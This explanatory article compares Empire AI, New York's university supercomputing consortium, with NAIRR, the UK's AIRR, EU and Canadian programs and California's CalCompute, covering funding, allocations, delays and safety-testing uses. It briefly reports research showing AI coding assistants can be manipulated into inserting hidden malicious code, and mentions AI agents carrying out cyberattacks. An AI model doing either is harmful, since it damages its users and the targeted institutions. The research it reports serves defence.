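# Empire AI and public AI compute: how New York's consortium compares with NAIRR, CalCompute and other initiatives

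## What public AI compute is and how Empire AI provides it

Empire AI is a consortium of ten universities and research institutions in New York State that runs shared supercomputers in Buffalo for artificial intelligence research. The state pays most of the cost, and the members and private donors pay the rest. Empire AI is one of several projects that supply public AI compute, meaning processing power that a government funds or organizes and offers to researchers for public purposes.

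### Compute, and why universities lack it

Compute is the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once. One GPU can run a small model, but training a large one takes many GPUs working together, so engineers link them into a cluster. A very large cluster is a supercomputer. Researchers who share a cluster each receive an allocation, a grant of computing time. They submit jobs to a queue, and scheduling software decides when each job runs.

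University researchers have far less compute than AI companies, mainly because they cannot pay for it. Companies can recover the cost of a cluster through future sales, but professors have to cover it with grants. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Among language-processing papers from 2025 that reported their GPU counts, only 11.7% used nine or more, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). The share for universities alone is probably lower, because that figure includes industry papers, which reported more capacity. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) compares whole institutions and puts the companies' advantage over universities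 at more than a thousandfold.

A government that wants to narrow this gap can buy a machine, pool existing machines, or pay for time on a company's. New York chose to buy, which takes the most money at the start and requires a building, a power supply and staff, but lets the owner decide who uses the machine and for what. Pooling, the approach of the federal National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), starts faster but depends on how much time the machines' owners will offer. Cloud credits, which are prepaid use of a company's computers, require no construction, but the government has no machine to show for them once they are spent.

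### The proposal, the members and the money

The idea came from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg L.P. *Empire AI*, a January 2024 post on venture capitalist Fred Wilson's blog AVC, describes a meeting the previous summer at which Secunda argued that universities lacked the AI infrastructure of the top technology companies. He proposed that New York's universities, government and philanthropists build a large shared facility upstate. He later persuaded Governor Kathy Hochul, the universities and Jim Simons, the mathematician and hedge fund founder. Newsday quoted Hochul in October 2024 as saying that Secunda "planted this idea".

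Hochul announced the consortium on January 8, 2024 (Akin Gump, *New York Announces Creation of Consortium Named 'Empire AI'*, 2024). Its seven founding members were Columbia University, Cornell University, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), the State University of New York (SUNY), the City University of New York (CUNY) and the Flatiron Institute, the Simons Foundation's center for computational science. Mount Sinai's Icahn School of Medicine, the University of Rochester and the Rochester Institute of Technology joined in 2025.

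Empire AI's first budget was a little over $400 million. Governor Hochul's office, in *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (2024), listed the sources as a $250 million state capital grant, $25 million from SUNY over ten years, and more than $125 million from the founding institutions and private partners. Under the original proposal, Columbia, Cornell, NYU and RPI would each contribute $25 million, according to StateScoop's *New York governor Hochul proposes AI research center*. The 2025 state budget added $90 million in capital, which raised the state's capital commitment to as much as $340 million and the total to more than $500 million, the Central New York Business Journal reported.

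These totals cover much more than computers. *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), a study by the consultancy HR&Advisors, puts the cost of construction and equipment for all three phases at $196 million between 2024 and 2027, with further large equipment purchases later. The original $400 million was meant to pay for building and running the facility for ten years.

Empire AI Consortium, Inc., a New York nonprofit corporation, runs the project. Secunda chairs its board, which includes state officials and representatives of the universities. Robert Harrison, a professor at SUNY's Stony Brook University, became interim executive director in October 2024 and wrote many of the consortium's operating rules. Stacie Bloom, Harrison and six others wrote the consortium's own account of its design, the four-page paper *Empire AI* (2025). In a guide also titled *Empire AI*, Columbia University asks its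 researchers to cite that paper so that the consortium can track the work it supports.

### Who gets time, and how much

Only faculty and staff of member institutions may lead a project, and everyone working on it must belong to a member, unless the executive director grants an exception. Harrison's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources* also bars confidential data and requires a short report, which Empire AI may publish, at the end of each allocation.

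Empire AI measures computing time in service units. An hour on one GPU in Alpha, the first machine, uses one unit, and an hour on one of the newer GPUs in Beta, the second, uses two. Harrison (2025), in *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta*, estimates that the two machines together deliver about 6.3 million units a year and puts each institution's share at 700,000. The shares are equal regardless of size, so SUNY, with 64 campuses, gets as much as RPI. The total covers nine shares, though Empire AI has ten members. The call for proposals in University of Rochester's *Empire AI* (2025) is open to the nine academic members and does not list the Flatiron Institute.

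Each member then chooses its own projects. Rochester's vice president for research appoints a committee, which gives priority to proposals with a plan for outside funding and prefers applicants who have already tested the work on a local cluster. Columbia lets an approved project request up to 2,000 units at first and considers larger requests case by case.

Harrison's average case assumes 35 projects per member. Each project would receive about 20,000 units, enough to run 2.3 of Alpha's GPUs all year, fewer than the four GPUs that the typical academic in the 2024 survey could already use. Empire AI adds the ability to use many GPUs at once. If the queue allows, a project can use the same 20,000 units to run 100 GPUs for a little over eight days. Thomas Grant, a University at Buffalo researcher developing a model to predict how proteins change shape, told HR&A Advisors that a round of training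 that would have taken his team three months now takes one or two days.

Empire AI's GPU time is also cheap for users. Harrison estimates that 20,000 units of GPU time would cost about $80,000 from Amazon's cloud service. Columbia University quotes a rate of 50 cents a unit for Empire AI, or $10,000 for the same amount, and pays half of that for its own researchers. This comparison understates Empire AI's full cost because taxpayers and donors have already bought the hardware.

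During Alpha's first months, member universities took weekly turns having priority on part of the cluster, and the scheduler could interrupt other members' jobs to make room. Harrison, in *Institutional allocations and job scheduling/preemption*, announced that "fair share" scheduling would replace these turns from September 2025. Under such a system, a group that has recently used a lot of computing time moves down the queue.

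### Alpha, Beta and Gamma

| Phase | In use | Size | Cost, as estimated by HR&A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | October 2024 | 104 GPUs at first, 192 after an upgrade | $14 million |
| Beta | August 2026 | 288 GPUs | $42 million |
| Gamma | Expected late summer 2028 | Building with up to 15 megawatts of power | $140 million |

Alpha began as a gift from the Simons Foundation, which supplied about $7 million of computer equipment and some expert staff. The gift let research start six months after the state budget passed. The machine started with 104 Nvidia H100 GPUs in 13 servers, according to UAlbany's *Empire AI Alpha*, and Empire AI expanded it to 24 servers in the fall of 2025.

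The state's economic development agency approved $40 million for Beta in June 2025. The machine has 288 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Governor Hochul's office says in *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) that it has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training models and 40 times its capacity for running them. Rochester gave lower figures in an earlier call for proposals to its researchers, up to about seven times and 20 times. These multiples depend heavily on the task and on which version of Alpha is the baseline.

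The same announcement called Beta "the most powerful academic research computer in the country". The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, offers a partial check on that claim. Alpha ranked 243rd when it launched, and HR&A projected in December 2025 that Beta would have placed in the top 50. HR&A presented that projection beside the 11-fold figure, which the governor's office uses for AI training. But the TOP500 measures how fast a machine solves a huge set of linear equations in high-precision arithmetic. AI training mostly uses low-precision arithmetic, so a machine can be 11 times faster at training while its TOP500 score rises much less.

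The state's claim that Beta is more powerful than any other American university's machine remains unproven, and even a place in the top 50 would not prove it. HR&A's table of comparable systems, which includes the University of Florida's HiPerGator 4.0 and the University of Texas's Frontera, compares their hosts and users but gives no speeds. Columbia, a founding member, instead describes the next phase, Gamma, as the facility "meant to make" Empire AI the most powerful academic AI computer in the country.

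Gamma is Empire AI's permanent home, a 46,000-square-foot building on the University at Buffalo's North Campus described in Buffalo Rising's *Local Contractors Wanted for $74.5 Million Empire AI Project at UB* (2026). The center will run on hydropower, use outside air for cooling most of the year, and warm campus buildings with its waste heat. When Hochul paused discretionary state permits for new hyperscale data centers in July 2026, she exempted Empire AI.

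The opening has still slipped by more than a year. In August 2025, Harrison expected Gamma to start operating around June 2027. A year later, the governor's office gave the end of 2027 as the completion date, and Empire AI's *Who We Are* still lists it. Hochul broke ground on November 19, 2026, and University at Buffalo's *Officials break ground on Empire AI's permanent home at UB* (2026) now puts the start of operations in late summer 2028. Part of the latest change is because operations can start months after the building is completed. But Columbia expects completion in early 2028, so the building itself is also behind schedule.

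### What the research has produced so far

The fullest account of results is a December 2025 study by HR&A, commissioned by Friends of Empire AI, a group that supports the project. HR&A counted 139 research projects on Alpha: 52 in technology and digital media, 47 in biotechnology and life sciences, and 40 in advanced manufacturing and clean technology. Columbia had 34 projects and Cornell 27, together 44% of the total, while SUNY had 22 and CUNY 11. Institutions with equal shares of computing time had different numbers of projects, but the count doesn't measure how much time each project used.

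The study's best-known figure is a potential gain of $266 million a year in research productivity. HR&A estimated that the three New York industries that matched the projects, which together produce about $257 billion a year, spend roughly $22 billion on research and development. It then applied a finding from a 2022 paper by the economists Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson that AI could raise the annual growth of research productivity from 0.9% to 2.1%. The difference is 1.2 percentage points, and 1.2% of $22 billion is about $266 million. HR&A extended the gain over ten years to get $2.7 billion, which it called a return of more than five times the investment.

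The calculation uses no data about Empire AI itself, such as the number of GPUs or results from the 139 projects, so a cluster half the size would have produced the same $266 million. HR&A says the figure holds if tools and models from Empire AI become standard in all three industries. It also credits Empire AI with the whole gain, although companies in those industries can adopt AI tools from many other suppliers. The figure is better read as a rough value for AI-assisted research across much of New York's economy, and Empire AI might bring about some unknown part of it.

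The ten case studies in the same report are closer to evidence, although they rest on interviews with researchers whom HR&A selected partly for their potential impact, and most describe early work. They support the narrower point that access to many GPUs shortens projects. Faster projects may not produce better science, as the title of *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* suggests.

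### Objections and replies

Hochul's office argued for Empire AI in 2024 by saying that researchers, public interest organizations and small companies were "being left behind" by large technology firms. But the terms of use cover only researchers at member institutions, so Empire AI is not a resource for the whole state. A professor at Syracuse University, which is not a member, needs the executive director's permission to use a machine that state taxpayers largely paid for. Supporters can answer that SUNY and CUNY bring in most of the state's public campuses and that the consortium has already admitted three new members. The limit is also practical, because private universities would have less reason to contribute $25 million each if outsiders got the same access for free.

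Medical researchers also cannot yet store protected health data on the machines, although health is among the project's main themes. Columbia expects part of Beta to meet the legal requirements for this data by late 2026 or early 2027.

Delays have also cut into researchers' time on Beta. Rochester invited proposals in August 2025, expecting Beta to be running by December and allocations to last until the end of November 2026. The state declared Beta fully online on August 5, 2026, which left those projects about four months of the promised year. Building in phases arguably limited the damage, since researchers had Alpha throughout and will have Beta while Gamma is built. But chips age quickly, and by late summer 2028 the design of Alpha's H100s will be about six years old.

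The most political objection to Empire AI concerns New York's history. In January 2024, City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, predicted that the plan would lead to "cronyism, self-dealing, and wasted tax dollars". Its main example was a solar-panel factory in Buffalo, the centerpiece of former Governor Andrew Cuomo's development program. The state spent roughly $1 billion on the plant, and a bid-rigging scandal there led to federal charges against construction executives and senior officials (WSHU, 2025). City Journal also doubted that professors or state officials could supervise such a complex facility, and it quoted AI researcher Oren Etzioni's worry that New York would "reinvent the wheel".

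Unlike the solar factory, which depended on one company's plans for a product, Empire AI buys standard equipment for universities that already want to use it. Its two working machines also answer much of the doubt about competence, but not all of it, because Gamma is by far the largest construction job of the three and has only just begun. City Journal also asked whether a state consortium could keep up with companies spending tens of billions of dollars, and the skeptics were right that it could not. HR&A itself notes that training a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, takes months on thousands of GPUs, while Beta has 288 GPUs shared by nine institutions.

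### Testing AI systems at Binghamton

A machine of that size is better suited to studying AI models than to building the largest ones, and in November 2026 New York opened a center to study them. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will use Empire AI's computing power (News 12, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026). Its job is to independently test frontier systems, the most advanced AI models (Daws, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*, 2026). A $30 million private gift and $25 million in capital from SUNY pay for the center.

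Until then, AI safety research had been hard to identify among Empire AI's projects. HR&A sorted the 139 projects by industry and had no category for safety. The closest of its ten case studies to safety research is a Cornell project on language models that users can control more reliably.

What the center can test will depend on its access to models as well as computing time. With enough GPUs, its researchers can run, examine or retrain any model whose developer has published the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private, so to test those the center will need the companies' cooperation or will have to send the models prompts as any customer can. The center may also have to compete for computing time. Binghamton is a SUNY campus, so unless Empire AI makes a separate arrangement, the center's hours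 will come out of the 700,000 units shared by all SUNY projects.

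## National programs: the US NAIRR and the UK AI Research Resource

Researchers whose universities do not belong to Empire AI can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which serves the whole country. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, leads the program. NAIRR gives researchers time on machines that federal agencies, universities and companies already run, and has no supercomputer of its own. The British government, like New York, bought supercomputers for its researchers, but on a much larger scale.

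### The plan of 2023 and the pilot of 2024

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress called for a task force to plan a national AI research resource. The task force, led by NSF and the White House science office, published its plan in January 2023 and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. About $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, in rounds of $750 million every two years to keep the hardware current. An operating organization would run the program for $55 million to $65 million a year.

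Congress did not fund that plan. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required a pilot, which NSF opened in January 2024. The pilot relied on federal agencies for time on existing supercomputers and on companies for cloud credits, software and access to their models. At the launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. By September 2025, 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners had joined NSF in the pilot, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), NSF's call for an organization to run the program.

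### From application to allocation

A team applies through the pilot's web portal, describing its project and the computing it needs. If reviewers approve the request, the team receives an allocation on a particular machine or cloud service. It gets no money, so it needs other funding for salaries and other costs. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post from a company that sells grant-writing software, describes a monthly allocation cycle that is separate from NSF's grant competitions.

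One team that went through this process came from Cornell, whose researchers can also use Empire AI because the university is a founding member. The team received a startup allocation for KnotGym, a simulated 3D environment in which an AI model looks at images of a rope and tries to tie, untie or reshape a knot. The researchers used NAIRR's computers to train and test several kinds of AI system. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the systems did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex. The team presented the work at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

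NAIRR's total capacity is hard to express as one number, because contributions arrive as machine hours, cloud credits and access to models. In one such contribution, NSF announced, the cloud company Voltage Park promised a million hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs. That would run 114 GPUs for a year, slightly more than Empire AI's first machine had when it opened. Harrison's estimate of what Empire AI's two machines deliver in a year is about six times as large. At the Amazon price Harrison used, the gift would be worth about $4 million.

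### Results so far

The pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states with AI resources in its first two and a half years, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center announcement *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF had counted over 400 after 18 months, so the pace rose from about 22 a month to about 40 over the following 12 months. In September 2026, NSF announced a lower figure of more than 800 research projects, probably because it left out classroom users.

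These figures measure NAIRR's reach, but not how much computing each team received or how many applicants NSF turned away, so they don't show whether the supply is adequate. NAIRR has spread its resources over far more places than Empire AI has, which most benefits professors at small colleges in states with no supercomputer.

NAIRR also has a clearer commitment to AI safety research than Empire AI had before the Binghamton center opened. One of its four official goals is to advance the "interpretability, security, and trust" of AI. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. NSF's examples include the National Deep Inference Fabric, a Northeastern University project that will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. It uses NAIRR resources along with DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing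 Applications in Illinois. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a tool called MalInstructCoder and found that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. Both projects need access to a model's workings or its training, which the ordinary chat version of a commercial model does not provide.

### What the Operations Center does

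Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order a year earlier, but his administration kept the program. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a lean, permanent organization to run NAIRR. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

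The money pays for staff and services. The two centers will build a single national portal, train and support users, coordinate the organizations that contribute resources, and gradually take over the pilot's functions. They must also set up a forum through which users elect a chair and a board. According to NSF's solicitation, the center "will NOT be funded to acquire or operate the physical hardware" used for researchers' projects, apart from minor supporting equipment. The center also may not use the award to do its own research or to run competitions that choose which resources to fund. NSF will review its performance after two years and may renew the award for five more.

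The award made NAIRR easier to use and more likely to last, but it added no GPUs. Some new capacity may come from NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a large supercomputing project with a separate budget, which the Texas center also leads. The center's director, Dan Stanzione, told Bruch that the facility would provide computing that NAIRR users need. NSF has also started a $100 million program of state and regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which the Operations Center will coordinate with.

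The award averages $7 million a year, while the task force wanted $55 million to $65 million for the same kind of organization. San Diego and Texas already run national computing services, which saves some of the cost. Bruch reports, for example, that the portal will build on software Texas already uses. But a budget this size still limits how much individual help the center can give researchers who have never used a supercomputer, the people NAIRR is most meant to reach.

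### What Congress has approved

Congress has funded the NAIRR pilot but has not passed a law specifically authorizing NAIRR. It provided $30 million for the pilot in fiscal year 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. That is roughly 7% of the average annual budget in the task force's plan, which was about $430 million.

The $30 million that Congress has set aside specifically for NAIRR is also small compared with Empire AI. At Harrison's cloud price, it would buy about 7.5 million GPU hours, slightly more than the 6.3 million units that Empire AI's two machines deliver each year to a single state. This comparison excludes the federal supercomputers in NAIRR's pool, which other budget lines pay for.

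The CREATE AI Act is the main bill to establish the program permanently. Committees in both chambers approved an earlier version in 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it died at the end of that Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, reintroduced it in March 2025. At a House hearing described in NYU's *NAIRR 'Essential' to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*, computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich testified that "We simply cannot compete against China" without NAIRR. She saw a need for the national program even though she had a state machine available through her employer, NYU, a founding member of Empire AI.

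The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB2385* listed no vote by the full House. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would require NSF to establish NAIRR if the agency's director judged the pilot a success. Researchers, teachers and students at American colleges and nonprofits could use it, as could federal agencies and small companies that have received federal funding. NSF could charge fees but would have to keep a free tier. The bill authorizes no specific amount of money, so the size of the free tier would depend on each year's budget.

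Those budgets could shrink. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF promises to support moving NAIRR beyond the pilot but proposes $655 million for all of its AI work, down from $965 million in fiscal year 2025. Reports of a $400 million increase for NAIRR are hard to reconcile with this request, because its AI chapter includes no such increase and $400 million would be more than 60% of the proposed AI budget. The House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting NSF's total budget by 20%, compared with about 55% in the president's request, according to the *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organizations.

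### Does NAIRR deepen dependence on AI companies?

NAIRR exists partly because a few companies hold most of the computing power for AI, and it relies on some of those companies for its own. Two research groups that study technology's effects on society, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, objected in 2021, while the NAIRR task force was still at work. They argued that a national resource built on commercial clouds would strengthen the largest technology companies, to which it was supposed to offer an alternative.

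Researchers who depend on donated computing could lose it if a donor stops giving when the publicity fades or its own need for chips grows. Students who learn on one company's cloud may keep buying from it when they have their own budgets. Dependence is riskiest for research on the donors' own products, because a scientist who finds a serious flaw in a company's model may need that company's goodwill to continue the work. No evidence has emerged that a NAIRR donor has punished a critic, but researchers might avoid awkward questions even without being threatened.

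Supporters reply that Congress had declined to pay for public computing on the same scale as the donations, and that without the gifts many of the 900 teams would have had less computing or none. NAIRR has more than 25 private partners, so it can survive the loss of one, and researchers who want to avoid companies altogether can ask for time on a federal machine. Public ownership does not end dependence on companies, since Empire AI, like almost everyone else, buys its chips from Nvidia.

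The reply is right about the short term, but it is a weaker defense of a permanent program. Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged more at the launch than Congress appropriated for 2026, and the CREATE AI Act would direct NSF to seek further in-kind contributions without guaranteeing money for public machines. Depending on a supplier is also different from depending on a donor, because Nvidia can charge New York more for its next cluster but can't take back the one in Buffalo. The $2.25 billion the task force proposed for resources would have answered most of the objection, because NSF could have treated company gifts as a supplement.

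### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two publicly funded supercomputers run by universities. The larger, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU with a conventional processor. It opened fully in July 2025, a month after it entered the TOP500 ranking in 11th place. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs and went into service earlier. In November 2023 the government tripled its AIRR budget to £300 million for both sites.

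Isambard-AI has about 19 times as many GPUs as Empire AI's Beta, but Beta's chips are newer. Empire AI counts each Beta GPU as two older ones, which makes Isambard-AI about seven times the size of Alpha and Beta combined. Isambard-AI is big enough to train fairly large models from scratch, although leading companies now use far bigger clusters.

The British program has also had a less steady budget than New York's. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that it said the Conservatives had announced without funding. The cut took £500 million from AIRR's expansion and £800 million from a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh, though Isambard-AI and Dawn went ahead. The government changed course in June 2025, when it promised up to £750 million for Edinburgh. The following month, in its Compute Roadmap, it committed more than £1 billion to expanding AIRR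 twentyfold by 2030.

The target is 420 "AI exaflops", up from about 21. An AI exaflop is a quintillion calculations a second in low-precision arithmetic. Newer chips do this arithmetic much faster than older ones, so the government can reach the target with far fewer than 20 times as many GPUs. Researchers whose work needs higher precision or is limited by memory will still gain, but by less than a factor of 20. The first large addition under the plan was a system at Cambridge with six times the site's existing computing power. The government announced £36 million for it in January 2026, and it was due that spring.

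Researchers across the UK can apply to use AIRR through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, and so can small companies. The clearest difference from Empire AI is that neither a researcher's university nor its region has to buy a share first. But AIRR depends on one government's budget, and the events of 2024 showed how quickly that can change. Empire AI also gets money from its members and donors, and it has a group of institutions with reason to defend it.

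When the UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, before Isambard-AI was finished, it promised the institute priority access to AIRR. The institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The Binghamton center may not have similar priority on Empire AI.

Safety researchers outside the institute can apply for AIRR time like other British scientists. They can also apply to the Alignment Project, a fund the institute launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as intended. It offers grants of up to £1 million and provides computing support as Amazon cloud credits. Cloud credits suit a fund open to applicants from other countries, but they also make the government rely on a company for part of its safety research, even though it has its own AI supercomputers.

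### The European Union and Canada

The EU and Canada pay for public machines and, unlike Empire AI, make helping companies a central aim. The EU's AI Factories combine supercomputers with technical support for researchers, startups and small businesses. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, had selected 19 AI Factories by October 2025. It typically shares the cost of a machine with the host country, and users from any participating country can apply for access. Canada announced a C$2 billion strategy in 2024, with up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, C$700 million to encourage private data centers and C$300 million to help smaller companies buy computing time. Its November 2025 budget included C$925.6 million over five years for large public AI infrastructure, most of it from money already set aside.

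## CalCompute in California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 53 requires a plan for CalCompute, a proposed public cloud computing cluster for AI that researchers and others would use. The law provides no money to build the cluster, and the legislature has not yet appropriated the money needed for the plan.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener first proposed CalCompute in SB 1047, an AI safety bill introduced on February 7, 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to publish safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and undergo annual outside audits. The UC CalCompute Coalition, a group of University of California students, alumni and faculty that campaigns for the project, describes the bill's CalCompute as a cluster for startups, researchers and community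 groups that could not otherwise afford large-scale computing.

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it singled out models by size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. His objection did not concern CalCompute, but the veto blocked it along with the rest of the bill.

Newsom then asked a group of AI researchers and policy experts for advice on regulation. In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, which committee staff at the California State Assembly described as narrower and "light-touch". It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to hire auditors. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

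CalCompute changed much less than the rest of the bill between SB 1047 and SB 53. In both versions, a consortium within the state's Government Operations Agency would design the cluster, and nothing would start without an appropriation. SB 53 moved the design deadline back a year, to January 1, 2027. SB 1047 required the appropriation to be in a budget act, according to a summary on LegiPlex, a database of legislation. SB 53 also allows one in any "other measure", so lawmakers can fund the plan through a separate bill if the annual budget leaves it out.

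### Why supporters put compute in a safety bill

Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to support innovation "while putting in place commonsense guardrails". The safety rules were the guardrails, and CalCompute was the most direct support for innovation. Opponents of SB 1047, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and Representative Nancy Pelosi, had argued that it was too broad and could stifle open-source AI. CalCompute gave supporters something to offer the academics and small companies who feared the bill.

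Supporters also worried about the power of a few companies. The UC CalCompute Coalition's *What Is CalCompute?* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the world's cloud market and puts the cost of training a leading model at $80 million to $100 million. A startup may have to rent computing power from a company that has invested in a rival. The coalition's partners include the AI safety group Secure AI and the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against monopolies.

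A cluster the size of Empire AI's is too small to train a competitor to the leading models, so these figures support the case for helping researchers and small companies more than the case for challenging large ones.

A more direct reason to put the two subjects in one bill is that outside safety researchers need computing power to check developers' claims. SB 53 only implies this purpose. It calls for CalCompute to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but it reserves no computing time for safety research.

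### What section 11546.8 requires

SB 53 placed CalCompute in section 11546.8 of the Government Code. The section creates a consortium of 14 members, who would be reimbursed for expenses but not paid.

| Seats | Whom the members represent | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Universities, other research institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
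| 3 | Labor organizations | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest groups | Senate Rules Committee |

The secretary, whom the governor appoints, would choose eight of the 14 members. The section reserves no seats for AI companies, although their employees could qualify as technical experts. The labor seats reflect a concern with jobs, as does the section's question about how CalCompute could use existing public employees.

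The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to place CalCompute within the University of California "to the extent possible", so it could still recommend another host. UC has experience with large machines, notably at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will also help run NAIRR. If UC becomes the host, it may accept private donations for CalCompute. Empire AI similarly started with a gift of equipment from the Simons Foundation.

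CalCompute must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it and train its users. The section does not name the owner, but the requirement rules out a program that only gives researchers credits for a company's cloud. California could still buy chips from Nvidia or hire contractors. The consortium would have to show that any deal with a company met the ownership requirement and respected the preference for UC.

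The consortium's main task is a framework report to the legislature with seven parts:

- a survey of the public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure already in California
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of money
- a structure for governing and operating it
- rules for its use, including how to choose users and projects
- an analysis of the state's technology workforce
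- details of any proposed partnerships with companies or other outside organizations
- ways to give priority to the current public sector workforce

The section leaves most of the details a prospective user would want to the report. It does not set a number of GPUs, a construction budget or an opening date. The consortium dissolves once the agency submits the report, and the legislature would still have to decide whether to build the cluster and how to pay for it.

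The last clause delays all of this until the legislature appropriates money for the section's purposes, but it sets no minimum amount. Because the members would work without pay, planning could start with enough money to cover their expenses and some staff.

### The missing appropriation and the independent consortium

The state left CalCompute out of its budget during the May 2026 review, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). Without an appropriation, the Government Operations Agency cannot convene the official consortium, and the January 1, 2027 deadline has no legal force. The UC CalCompute Coalition had already been seeking candidates for all 14 seats.

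An independent group that was working with the agency formed its own consortium. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop. The 2026 CalCompute Consortium includes Empire AI and researchers from seven California universities, among them Stanford and the University of Southern California. Empire AI's contribution is unclear, but its staff could offer experience that the Californians lack, since they have bought two machines and divided the computing time among universities.

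The group shares a website with the UC CalCompute Coalition, so it appears to have grown out of it. A nonprofit named CalCompute, which directs donors to the same site, has sought money for the framework report through Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects. It asked for $3,700 for AI language models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 to rent computing time for experiments.

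The independent consortium differs from the official one mainly in who chose its members. It guarantees no seats to unions or public interest groups, and neither house of the legislature appointed any of its members. Its organizers also want the state to build CalCompute. This matters most for CalCompute's planned study of when owning machines becomes cheaper than renting them, because a group that exists to promote a public cluster has an obvious interest in the result.

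CalCompute also claims a "mandate" for its work, but section 11546.8 assigns the report to the agency and is not yet in effect. Legislators can treat the group's findings as expert evidence. If they want the official process, they will have to appropriate money for it and almost certainly extend the deadline, which is less than a month away.

The independent group's report had not appeared by December 1, 2026, when StateScoop wrote that the group expected to finish it by January 1. The state's list of required reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no filing in August. Romo also wants to keep an up-to-date map of which institutions and communities have computing capacity and which need it. Even if California never builds a cluster, the map could help institutions share the machines they have.

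### Paying for CalCompute with a surcharge on safety tests

The Government Operations Agency gave CalCompute a more specific purpose in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it published on November 16, 2026. The paper proposes, among other measures, a publicly owned and operated CalCompute on which independent researchers could test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security flaws. Newsom had ordered the paper in September, after AI agents carried out cyberattacks on governments, banks and companies. Four outside experts advised the agency, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

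A surcharge on AI safety testing would fund CalCompute. In September 2026, Newsom signed a law that creates a framework for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess AI systems for risk (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). The agency now wants to make these assessments mandatory. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout the training, development and deployment of their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would pay the verification organizations a fee, and the state would add the surcharge to it. At a hypothetical rate of 5%, a developer that paid $10 million for testing would owe another $500,000 for CalCompute.

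This arrangement would not draw on the general budget, which had just left out CalCompute. Developers would have to pay the charge, so unlike a company that donates to NAIRR, they could not withdraw their support if researchers found a flaw in their models.

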